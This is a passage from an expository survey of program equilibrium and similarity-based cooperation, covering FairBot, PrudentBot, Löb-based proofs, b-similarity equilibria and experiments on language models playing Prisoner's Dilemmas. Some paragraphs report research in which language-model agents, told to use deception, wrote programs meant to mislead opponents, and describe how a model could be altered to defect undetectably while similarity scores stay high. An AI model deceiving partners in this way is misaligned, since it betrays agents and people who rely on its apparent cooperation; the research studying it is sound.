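The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 1 − ε. If θ is greater than 1 − ε, PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves the false statement that this probability is at least θ. PA+1 has no such proof, so PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot averages 1.3 and the ε-grounded FairBot 0.9, when both could have had 3. This pair isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by switching to FairBot. The original PrudentBot, which in effect has a θ of 1, fails in this way for every ε above zero. (Oesterheld's separate proposition about this pair lists θ = 1 − ε as a failure, but his proof and his main theorem correctly count it as cooperation.)

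A designer who doesn't know which ε other people will choose could set θ at 1/3, which is low enough for every ε that the theorem allows. The standard payoffs don't justify a lower threshold. Suppose an opponent is certain to cooperate if PrudentBot does, and responds to PrudentBot's defection as it responds to DefectBot's. If it defects against DefectBot with probability θ, it cooperates with probability a = 1 when PrudentBot cooperates and b = 1 − θ when PrudentBot defects, so a − b = θ. Cooperating is better than defecting only if a − b exceeds 1/3, so with a lower threshold PrudentBot would cooperate with some programs that it should defect against.

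### Seven programs compared

The table adds CliqueBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector to Oesterheld's four programs. It assumes that ε and θ are in the range his theorem requires. Each entry gives the row program's action first. C means cooperate, D means defect, and d means cooperate with probability ε and otherwise defect. A dagger marks an outcome derived here from the programs' definitions.

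| | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot | CliqueBot | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| CIMCIC | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| ε-grounded FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | d, D† | C, C† | d, D |
| CliqueBot | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, d† | C, C | D, C† | D, D† |
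| Cooperator | C, C | C, C | C, D | C, C† | C, D† | C, C | C, D |
| Defector | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, d | D, D† | D, C | D, D |

CliqueBot defects against the other six programs. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot defect in return because they never cooperate with a defector. Oesterheld says all four of his programs defect against CliqueBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

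PrudentBot is the only one of Oesterheld's four programs that defects against the unconditional cooperator, as PrudentBot's designers intended. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates whenever CIMCIC does, and this follows from a proof that the opponent cooperates.

If each program plays one game against every program in the table, including a copy of itself, and ε is 0.1, PrudentBot gets a total of 18, FairBot and CIMCIC get 17, and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 16.8. CliqueBot gets 12.3, the cooperator 12 and the defector 10.3. This ranking depends on which programs take part. With eight unconditional cooperators instead of one, the defector would get 38.3, slightly more than FairBot's 38. PrudentBot would get 46 because, like the defector, it exploits the cooperators.

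Three of PrudentBot's entries assume that it can search through proofs of any length. Duclaux and colleagues show that if all the programs have the same limit on proof length, PrudentBot's games against FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copy end in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Which outcome occurs depends on the open question of how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. The ε-grounded FairBot should avoid this difficulty, because it defects against DefectBot after running it rather than after a failed proof search.

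### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot is the length-limited FairBot, and CupodBot is its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, against each other, DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved this in November 2026 for every length limit k, provided both programs share that limit and use a particular proof system. With the standard payoffs, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

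Critch and colleagues considered an argument from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two should always do opposite things. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it would have to defect while the other program cooperates. The argument has a gap, because the swap doesn't change the proof checker inside each program. Proving that a program cooperates might take fewer characters than proving that its mirror image defects, so one program's proof search could succeed while the other's failed.

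Duclaux and colleagues close the gap with a proof system that treats the two acts alike. The system is PA plus two symbols, one for each act, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof, which has the same length because length is measured by the number of symbols. They call this swap transposition.

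The swap also has to turn a statement about DupocBot into one about CupodBot. Proofs normally refer to a program by a code number, which would stay the same when the act symbols changed places. The authors instead build each program's name from an expression that contains the act symbols, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose DupocBot plays X against CupodBot.
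2. Swap the acts everywhere. Corresponding searches succeed or fail together, so CupodBot plays the opposite of X against DupocBot.
3. If X were "cooperate", DupocBot would have cooperated with a defector, which the soundness of the proof system rules out.
4. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

When CupodBot plays DupocBot, each program searches for a proof of what the other will do, but neither search succeeds because no such proof fits within the length limit k. Each program therefore takes its default action, so CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the same argument works for any k.

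CupodBot therefore can't join the four programs in Oesterheld's theorem. Its game against CIMCIC remains open, again because of uncertainty about proof length.

The program DIMCID defects if it can prove that its opponent would defect if DIMCID cooperated. This description is misleading, because Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a high enough proof-search limit DIMCID defects against every program. Critch and colleagues had stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because the first half of that conditional would be false. DIMCID would then defect. Since this shows that DIMCID defects if it provably defects, Löb's theorem implies that it defects whatever its opponent does.

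### What the authors checked in Lean

The Lean proof assistant checked the result for DupocBot and CupodBot, the general theorem about transposition, and the length-limited version of Löb's theorem for this proof system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work a system needs to verify its own proofs is proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the work grows as a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. This step takes up about 96,000 of the formalisation's 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every proof. A reader still has to trust ten definitions, which determine what the theorems mean.

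The main collection contains twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. Lean theorems establish the outcome for 69 of these pairs. For each of the other nine, a theorem establishes how the outcome depends on whether particular proofs fit within the limit.

The formalisation includes the cooperation between FairBot and CIMCIC from Oesterheld's theorem, but it leaves out the ε-grounded FairBot because it models only deterministic programs.

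### What the cooperating programs share

Oesterheld's four programs share no code and don't all use the same method, but they share a way of responding to an opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues make this precise for a class of proof-based programs called modal agents, which includes FairBot and PrudentBot. A modal agent's action depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. If Peano arithmetic proves that two programs treat every opponent alike, a modal agent must treat those two programs alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because adding a comment to its opponent's code can change how CliqueBot responds.

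The outcome of a game between two modal agents depends only on the logical formulas that define them. An algorithm can compute this outcome from the formulas in finite time, even though the agents could never finish their unlimited proof searches. Critch and colleagues report that the algorithm is fast enough to run tournaments among dozens of agents.

Critch's 2016 theorem shows that any two programs he calls G-fair cooperate with each other, even if their code differs. A program is G-fair if a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates is guaranteed to make it cooperate too. The designers of two such programs don't need to know about each other. PrudentBot isn't G-fair, because it applies a second test before cooperating.

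This is a link between strategies rather than a correlation between acts. If one player replaces their program with a defector, FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot always defect in response, and the ε-grounded FairBot usually does. Unlike exact copies, these programs are linked because each can determine how the other will respond to it.

### Designs outside the theorem

All four programs contain an explicit instruction to cooperate under certain conditions. Another design with a similar aim may not achieve cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, which cooperates only if PA is consistent in a strong sense and a suitable proof exists that its opponent will cooperate. PA is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore find no proof and defect, and WaitFairBot defects in return.

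FairBot cooperates when it proves that its opponent will cooperate, even though defecting would give it 4 instead of 3. An expected-utility maximiser may have no such instruction. If it predicts its opponent's act and then chooses the best reply, it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does no better against these four programs than the unconditional defector. Such an agent would do better to submit a FairBot in its place, if the rules allowed it.

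A maximiser that uses EDT or FDT might realise that FairBot will cooperate only if it does, and so choose to cooperate for a payoff of 3 rather than 1. But FairBot would still need a proof that the agent will make that choice. The results of Critch and colleagues require an agent to be able to represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they take. The researchers expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but having them doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate when it finds the right proof.

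The theorem also assumes that the programs can analyse each other's code. If an unconditional cooperator's code is too complicated for FairBot to prove anything about it, FairBot defects and gets 4, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot can run the program and cooperate. Critch and colleagues see FairBot's behaviour as an advantage because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. The ε-grounded FairBot's own code must also be readable for it to cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot can't work out what that code does, FairBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot usually copies the defection.

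The theorem also does not guarantee that designers will choose any of these programs. Two unconditional defectors are still in equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of an ordinary game survives in its program game in the same way. PrudentBot does at least as well as the defector against each of the seven programs in the table, so a designer facing only those programs loses nothing by submitting PrudentBot instead.

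This advantage disappears if designers can submit any program. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. A program that defects only against PrudentBot would give PrudentBot a payoff of 1 and an unconditional defector a payoff of 4. They don't expect such programs to arise naturally, but they have not found a formal way to exclude them.

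## Similarity signals and agents that infer similarity

The programs in Oesterheld's compatibility theorem need access to the opponent's code. Agents usually know less about each other, but they may know that they come from the same developer or that they gave mostly the same answers on a test. A similarity signal reduces such knowledge to a number that an agent can use to judge how alike its decisions and its opponent's are. Since agents can then be anywhere between exact copies and strangers, one can ask how similar two agents must be before they should cooperate.

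### Policies that see only their difference

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study a game in which two people, the principals, each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy receives only a number measuring how much the two policies differ, which may include random noise, and outputs an action or probabilities over actions.

Their leading example uses the standard payoffs and a family of policies, each defined by a threshold θ. The true difference between two policies is the distance between their thresholds, and each policy receives this difference plus its own random number between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the sum is at most θ and otherwise defects. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the true difference is 0.25. The first policy cooperates if its random number is at most 0.25, so it cooperates a quarter of the time, and the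 second cooperates half the time.

If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the true difference is 0 and neither policy receives a number above 1, so both always cooperate. The table shows the results when one principal changes her threshold and the other keeps his at 1.

| Her threshold | Chance that her policy cooperates | Chance that his policy cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
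| 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both thresholds are 1 and she lowers hers by a small amount d. The difference that both policies receive then rises by d. His chance of cooperating falls by d, and hers falls by 2d because her threshold is also lower by d. She gains 2d by cooperating less but loses 3d because he cooperates less, so she is worse off by d. Once her threshold is at 0.5, her policy never cooperates, and lowering the threshold further only makes his policy defect more. Raising her threshold above 1 also makes his policy defect more, while hers still always cooperates. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

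In this game λ, the degree to which one agent's strategy follows the other's, is 1/2, because his chance of cooperating falls half as fast as hers. The standard payoffs require more than 1/3. The principal's choice also causes the other policy to receive a different number, so a causal decision theorist can accept the argument, as with CliqueBot and FairBot. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt the principals' point of view partly to avoid the dispute over what the agents themselves should do.

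Full cooperation is one of several equilibria. Two principals who both choose 0.5 are also in equilibrium, although their policies cooperate only half the time and earn 2 each. Two principals whose policies always defect are in equilibrium too.

Making the noise ten times as large changes nothing else if principals make their thresholds ten times as large too. The shape of the noise matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, a policy can be sure of cooperating with its copy only by ignoring the signal and always cooperating. The other player would do better by defecting against such a policy, so full cooperation is never an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues also examine a game in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 3. If the noise in that game is normally distributed, no equilibrium threshold can exceed the noise's most likely value, so policies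 cooperate at most half the time.

### Which outcomes a difference signal can support

Their main theorem shows that, in any two-player game, any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their threat points is the outcome of an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This holds even if the measure can only return 0 or 1, so a single bit can support the same range of outcomes as full access to source code.

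The proof designates a pair of policies and sets the difference to 0 if the principals submit exactly that pair, and to 1 otherwise. Each designated policy plays its agreed part when it receives 0 and punishes the other player when it receives 1. This is Tennenholtz's construction with the identity test moved from the programs to the signal. Whoever computes the signal must still detect every departure from the designated pair, so the theorem doesn't establish that a natural measure of similarity would support cooperation.

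The designated policies don't have to be alike. One can always cooperate while the other cooperates two thirds of the time, which gives their principals 2 and about 3.33, respectively. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this odd for a theory of similarity and prove it can't happen in the best equilibria if the game and the measure meet certain conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must be a sum of separate contributions from the two acts, as in the standard table. The measure must be symmetric between the players, and no policy may look closer to a given policy than an exact copy of that policy does. A policy must also be able to look as different as possible while playing any strategy its principal wants.

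Under these conditions, every equilibrium pays both players equally unless another equilibrium is better for both. A principal who earned less could submit a copy of the other's policy. That would make the policies look as similar as possible, and equilibrium policies treat similar-looking opponents better. The principals therefore have less reason to disagree about which equilibrium to choose than players who must choose one of Tennenholtz's texts.

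Duclaux and colleagues give each program a probability for every program its opponent might be, instead of a single number. Their version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs multiplied.

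### Training networks on the difference game

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks can learn threshold policies, so that nobody has to write them by hand. They used a harder version of the game, where cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to approximate. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −6. Each network receives the perceived difference from its opponent as an extra input, and the two networks take turns improving their replies to each other.

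Networks that started from random settings generally ended in mutual defection and averaged −5.26 over 26 runs. If the opponent doesn't respond to similarity, defecting is the best reply, so neither network gains by being the first to respond to it.

The researchers then trained each network separately before the two met. Each network learned to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated networks, which taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. Of 28 runs that began this way, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

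The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the preliminary training, then lost some of that cooperation while training against each other. Self-interested training can therefore preserve some similarity-based cooperation, but the researchers had to instill it first. They also warn that random networks are poor substitutes for realistic opponents. A network that has learned to tell its copy from a random network may still cooperate with a trained defector that looks fairly similar.

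### The b-similarity equilibrium

In the difference game, a principal can change how similar the policies look by submitting something else. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* develops a simpler concept in which the degree of similarity is fixed in advance. Suppose that everyone in a symmetric game uses the strategy s, and that one player considers switching to s′. She believes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b, and will otherwise stay with s. The strategy s is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no switch would raise her expected payoff, given that belief. (This b is a measure of similarity, not the b in a − b, which was the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent defects.)

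When b is 0, a player who considers switching from s to s′ expects everyone else to keep using s, so the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, she expects everyone to switch with her, so s must be the strategy that gives her the most when everyone uses the same one, which is the superrational answer.

To find the threshold for the standard table, suppose both players now cooperate with probability x and one considers changing hers to y. She expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 − b)x + by. Since a player's payoff is 1, minus her own probability of cooperating, plus three times the other's, she expects

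1 − y + 3[(1 − b)x + by] = 1 + 3(1 − b)x + (3b − 1)y.

Only the last term depends on y. If b is above 1/3, she does better by raising y whatever x is, so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty. If b is below 1/3, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. At exactly 1/3, any shared probability is an equilibrium. A single evidential reasoner faces the same threshold.

The threshold is (P − S)/(T − P) for any Prisoner's Dilemma in which R + P equals S + T. The paper's experiments use payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for mutual defection (P), 3 for a lone defector (T) and 0 for a lone cooperator (S), so the threshold is 1/2.

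With other payoffs, the equilibrium can change gradually as b rises instead of switching abruptly. If T is 5 instead of 4 in the standard table, both players defect in equilibrium when b is at most 1/4, and both cooperate with certainty when b is at least 2/3. Between those values, each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is two thirds at b = 0.5.

High similarity guarantees a good result in any symmetric game that has a b-similarity equilibrium. A player's payoff falls short of what the best shared strategy would give by at most the range of her payoffs times the chance that not everyone switches with her. If payoffs range from 0 to 4 and b is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 0.2 with two players and about 0.39 with three. But some games have no b-similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. The paper gives a two-player example with three acts in which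 each act loses to the next in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. With two players and two acts, an equilibrium always exists.

The paper offers the concept as a description of how language models behave and leaves open whether an ideally rational agent would follow it. The concept also does not help an agent find b, so two agents with different code still need some way to estimate it.

### Agents that are uncertain about their own algorithm

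*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that infer for themselves how similar they are to other agents. Standard models of learning treat an agent's policy as separate from the world it predicts. The "embedded Bayesian agent" instead assigns probabilities to whole universes that include the agent itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can be uncertain about which algorithm it is running.

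Because of this uncertainty, when the agent supposes that it will cooperate, it gives more weight to universes in which its algorithm cooperates. In some of these universes, its partner runs a similar algorithm and cooperates too, so the agent becomes more confident that its partner will cooperate. It then follows EDT, so it cooperates if it has seen good evidence that its partner is similar.

Suppose, for example, that the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner runs the same deterministic algorithm and a 90% chance that the partner is unrelated and cooperates half the time. It then learns how both acted in earlier games against the same third parties. If they acted alike in two games, the probability that they share an algorithm rises to 31%, and with three it rises to 47%. With the standard payoffs, the agent would defect after two such games and cooperate after three.

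The agent can draw this conclusion only if it has considered the right alternative explanations. If it had cooperated in all three games, a partner that always cooperates would have matched it just as often as a copy would. The agent could distinguish the two only by using games in which it defected.

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with other agents' acts. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents take their true similarities into account. When an embedded agent considers a different act, its expectations about the others' acts can change too, whereas a player in a correlated equilibrium holds the others' acts fixed. This is why cooperation can be stable for embedded agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

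Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the universes they consider possible include the true one. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains other agents that are also predicting the agent. They show how to satisfy it for idealised agents that consider every computable universe, using a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the equilibrium with true similarities. An agent that always cooperates never observes how its partner would have acted if it had defected, so it may be permanently mistaken about how similar they are.

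They also argue that agents should expect some similarity before they have any evidence of it. A universe containing two agents with nearly the same program has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because much of the description covers both. An agent that considers simpler universes more probable will therefore always see some connection between its own policy and its surroundings. The proof shows only that this connection is greater than zero, while cooperation in the standard game needs a connection greater than one third.

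The tickle defence applies here too, because an agent's deliberation stops being evidence once the agent is sure what its algorithm will return.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, apply the theory to foundation models, the large pretrained models behind most current AI agents. In simplified social dilemmas, agents that planned optimally with such models consistently settled into stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. To explain this, they propose that the agents infer from behaviour whether their partners are similar. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the agents see either a complete history of their play with each other or a record of how both played against the same third parties. The third-party record is the clearer test, because cooperation after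 a shared history might also come from ordinary reciprocity.

### Language models that are told how similar they are

The experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave language models a similarity score, so the models did not have to infer it. Each model was told the payoffs (2, 0, 3 and 1) and instructed to maximise its own points. It was also told that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own and that the other agent could see this figure too. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples of each decision. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The other, an older model called GPT-4o, chose more or less at random throughout the experiments.

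Six models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. The first three switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but went back to always defecting at higher levels.

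Models that defected at high similarity scores often started from the same premise as those that cooperated, that both players reason alike. At 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in one run that both players would defect because they reason identically and defecting is dominant for both. The premise alone doesn't determine which choice the players will make, and Lewis and Hofstadter disagreed over whether it is a reason to cooperate.

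With these payoffs, the b-similarity equilibrium predicts a switch to cooperation at 50%, but most of the models reached full cooperation only at higher scores. Part of the gap may come from how they interpreted the score. Most models that calculated an expected payoff assumed that a dissimilar partner would defect, which gives the 50% threshold. A few assumed that a dissimilar partner would do the opposite of what they did. The expected payoff is then 2X for cooperating and 3 − 2X for defecting, so cooperation is better only above 75%. More reasoning also brought behaviour closer to the prediction. When Gemini 3 Flash reasoned at high effort, it switched sharply at 50%.

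Changing the payoffs was a better test. Multiplying them all by 3 or by 10 leaves the predicted threshold at 50%, and the models' behavior did not change qualitatively. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, and the lone defector's payoff to 6 or 11, lowers the threshold to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%. A habit of being friendly to similar agents would not easily explain this, because the models responded to the payoffs as the formula predicts.

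Other changes had effects the formula doesn't predict. When the prompt said the agents were 30% different instead of 70% similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. In a three-player public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool, the predicted threshold is also 50%. But Gemma and DeepSeek never contributed more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini, of the five models tested, contributed at high rates.

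Another model classified the justifications in the reasoning that accompanied these choices. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent for every model at every score. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the score rose, reaching 96% in some conditions, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. So the models presented cooperation as the selfish choice. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined an answer, but here it agrees with how the models responded to changed payoffs.

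### Scores that carry no information

A score is useful only if it reflects something about how the agents decide. To see whether models would notice when it doesn't, the researchers told them the score came from a particular test. The tests included moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, expert-level exam questions and problems in decision theory. As controls, they added sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an external process had generated and assigned to each agent.

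Models cooperated at nearly the same rates whether the similarity score came from decision-theory problems or from a survey about career interests. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched completely. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. People make a related mistake, tending to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

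The models' rate of cooperation then depended on how similarity was measured, even though the models themselves became no more alike. The researchers computed real similarity scores for pairs of models and had them play. With these payoffs, the average rate of cooperation equals the average payoff minus 1. When the score was the rate of agreement on moral dilemmas, the models cooperated about 73% of the time. When it was the rate of agreement on expert-level exam questions, where their answers differed widely, they cooperated about 2% of the time. When each model instead read the other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, cooperation rose to about 62%.

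None of these scores depends on how a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game of Oesterheld and colleagues, by contrast, a principal who submits a less cooperative policy increases the measured difference reported to the other policy, which deters her. A developer who altered a language model only to make it defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma could leave its answers about morality and personality unchanged. The score would stay high, and the altered model would get the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. This is what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation. Either model can therefore gain by ignoring such a score, as it could with a public coin flip.

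One test compared the strategies that two models reported for this same game at every level of similarity. This comparison would have revealed a defector, so of all the tests, its score was closest to the signal in the difference game. The models began to cooperate only slightly earlier when they believed the score came from this test.

### Playing against the same model

Agents that run on the same model can be told so, and therefore need no similarity score. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that every other player was running the same model, and had them play one-shot games without communicating. They scored the results so that 0 is the joint payoff of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint payoff and −1 is the worst. For a two-action Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, this score would equal the average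 rate of cooperation.

Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two most capable models tested, came close to the best joint payoff in four of the seven types of game. It scored only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three: the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and the battle of the sexes, where players want to match but prefer different outcomes. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint payoff in five of the seven types.

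Shared identity helped in games that reward matching choices but hurt in games that reward different ones. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in the latter, because copies that reason the same way tend to make the same choice. Wei Dai's copies faced this problem too, but they could be told apart by their numbers. The players here had no agreed way to divide the roles, although they could have randomised.

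Team games were harder still. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the eleven smaller models on them, because of cost. When there were four to six players and three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

Sinishaw and colleagues compare their results with a Nash equilibrium rather than with the same models' play against strangers, so they can't tell how much of the cooperation came from knowing about the shared identity. Some models may be inclined to cooperate anyway. The nine-model study makes this less likely for recent models, since nearly all of them defected when nobody mentioned similarity. It also cites Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to share its reasoning rather than on whether the two are the same model. If that holds more widely, a shared name matters to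 these agents only as evidence of shared reasoning, and an agent of a different design could provide the same evidence.

### Models that write and read programs

Language models can also play program games, since they can write code and read an opponent's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative names, and 84% when the researchers also scrambled every variable name. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

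That accuracy would be enough to support cooperation in the standard one-shot game. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it predicts that its opponent will, and its predictions are right 84% of the time for cooperators and defectors alike. The agent then cooperates with probability 0.84 if its opponent cooperates and 0.16 if its opponent defects. The difference of 0.68 is about twice what is needed. But the test programs weren't written to mislead anyone, and a designer who knew how the agent made its mistakes could write a defector that it would mistake for a cooperator.

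In a further experiment, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the temptation payoff T set to 5. Each program received its opponent's code as input, and the agents could study earlier programs before writing new ones. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

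These programs mostly didn't rely on reading the opponent's code. They did so most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards, when the agents converged on simple variants of tit for tat. With ten rounds to play, a program can reward and punish earlier moves, so it has little need to prove or simulate what its opponent will do. The experiment therefore shows that models can read strategic code, but not that they would find anything like FairBot in a one-shot game.

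### From behaviour to justification

A model that switches at the predicted threshold is behaving as if it calculated an evidential expected payoff, but its success can't settle whether it should. At 100% similarity, two copies of Gemini 3 Flash get 2 each and two copies of GPT-5.4 mini get 1 each. This difference only renews the old dispute about whether causal reasoners' lower payoffs count against their reasoning, with language models as the players.

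The models' opinions don't settle the question either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes an evaluation by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. This doesn't establish that better reasoners converge on EDT, because models learn from human writing, which includes decades of argument about this game. A model that cooperates for superrational reasons may have found them persuasive or may be repeating them from that writing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same concern about the strategies their agents wrote.

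Intervening on one of the players wouldn't settle the dispute between causal theorists and evidentialists. Suppose an experimenter edits one copy's computation so that it defects, and the other copy still cooperates. Causal theorists would say they predicted this. Evidentialists would answer that the edited act didn't come from the shared reasoning, so it wasn't evidence of what the other copy would do.

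Behaviour can, however, test the estimates that an evidential argument depends on. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, so the chance that it cooperates is close to 0 whether or not its partner does. If Gemini 3 Flash plays against it and is falsely told that their similarity is 100%, Gemini cooperates and gets 0, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. Cooperating is a mistake here by evidential standards as well as causal ones, because GPT-5.4 mini's choice doesn't depend on Gemini's.

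## What a formal analysis would have to show

Experiments can show how particular models respond to each other, but showing which designs would cooperate in general would take a theorem. The claim that agents of different design can cooperate is too vague to prove or refute until we specify four things.

A formal analysis would have to specify the class of designs it covers. If any program is allowed, then for any given agent, some program will defect against it because of an arbitrary feature of the agent's code, so no agent cooperates with every program worth cooperating with.

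A formal analysis would also have to specify what each agent knows about the other. Duclaux and colleagues express this as a "transparency map", which assigns to each program the belief its opponent will receive about it. At one extreme, the belief identifies the program exactly. At the other, every program produces the same belief, so the players are playing the ordinary game.

A theorem must also specify how an agent evaluates "if I chose otherwise". When the agent is a fixed program, only one choice is logically possible, so the supposition that it chose otherwise is what Soares and Fallenstein call a counterpossible. They discuss two ways to formalise such suppositions, one based on graphs like those used in FDT and the other on searching for proofs.

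Finally, the analysis would need a measure of similarity other than the number of differences in the programs' text. Swapping the two return lines in FairBot changes very few characters, but the new program defects against exactly those opponents that provably cooperate with it. Two FairBots written in different programming languages may share almost no text and still cooperate.

### Three target theorems

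A *robustness theorem* would show that small changes to an agent's code or approximations do not end cooperation. More exactly, any two agents in some class would cooperate if the measured difference between them were below a fixed bound.

For programs that act on proofs, much of this is already known. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other, with one assuming that PA is consistent and the other that it isn't. *AI cooperation in practice* poses a similar puzzle about two programs that each return 1 if they can prove that both return the same value, and otherwise return 0. The programs may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. If both systems can prove that such a proof would make both programs return 1, and the limits are high enough, then by Löb's theorem both programs return 1.

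Suppose a system has a proof of k symbols that a statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of the statement itself, but how long the shortest such proof can be is an open problem, which Levine (2026) poses to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument for cooperation "from a possibility theorem into a budget" by limiting the proof length agents need. Critch and colleagues would like to extend the existing software for proof-based tournaments to report the proof length each agent needs.

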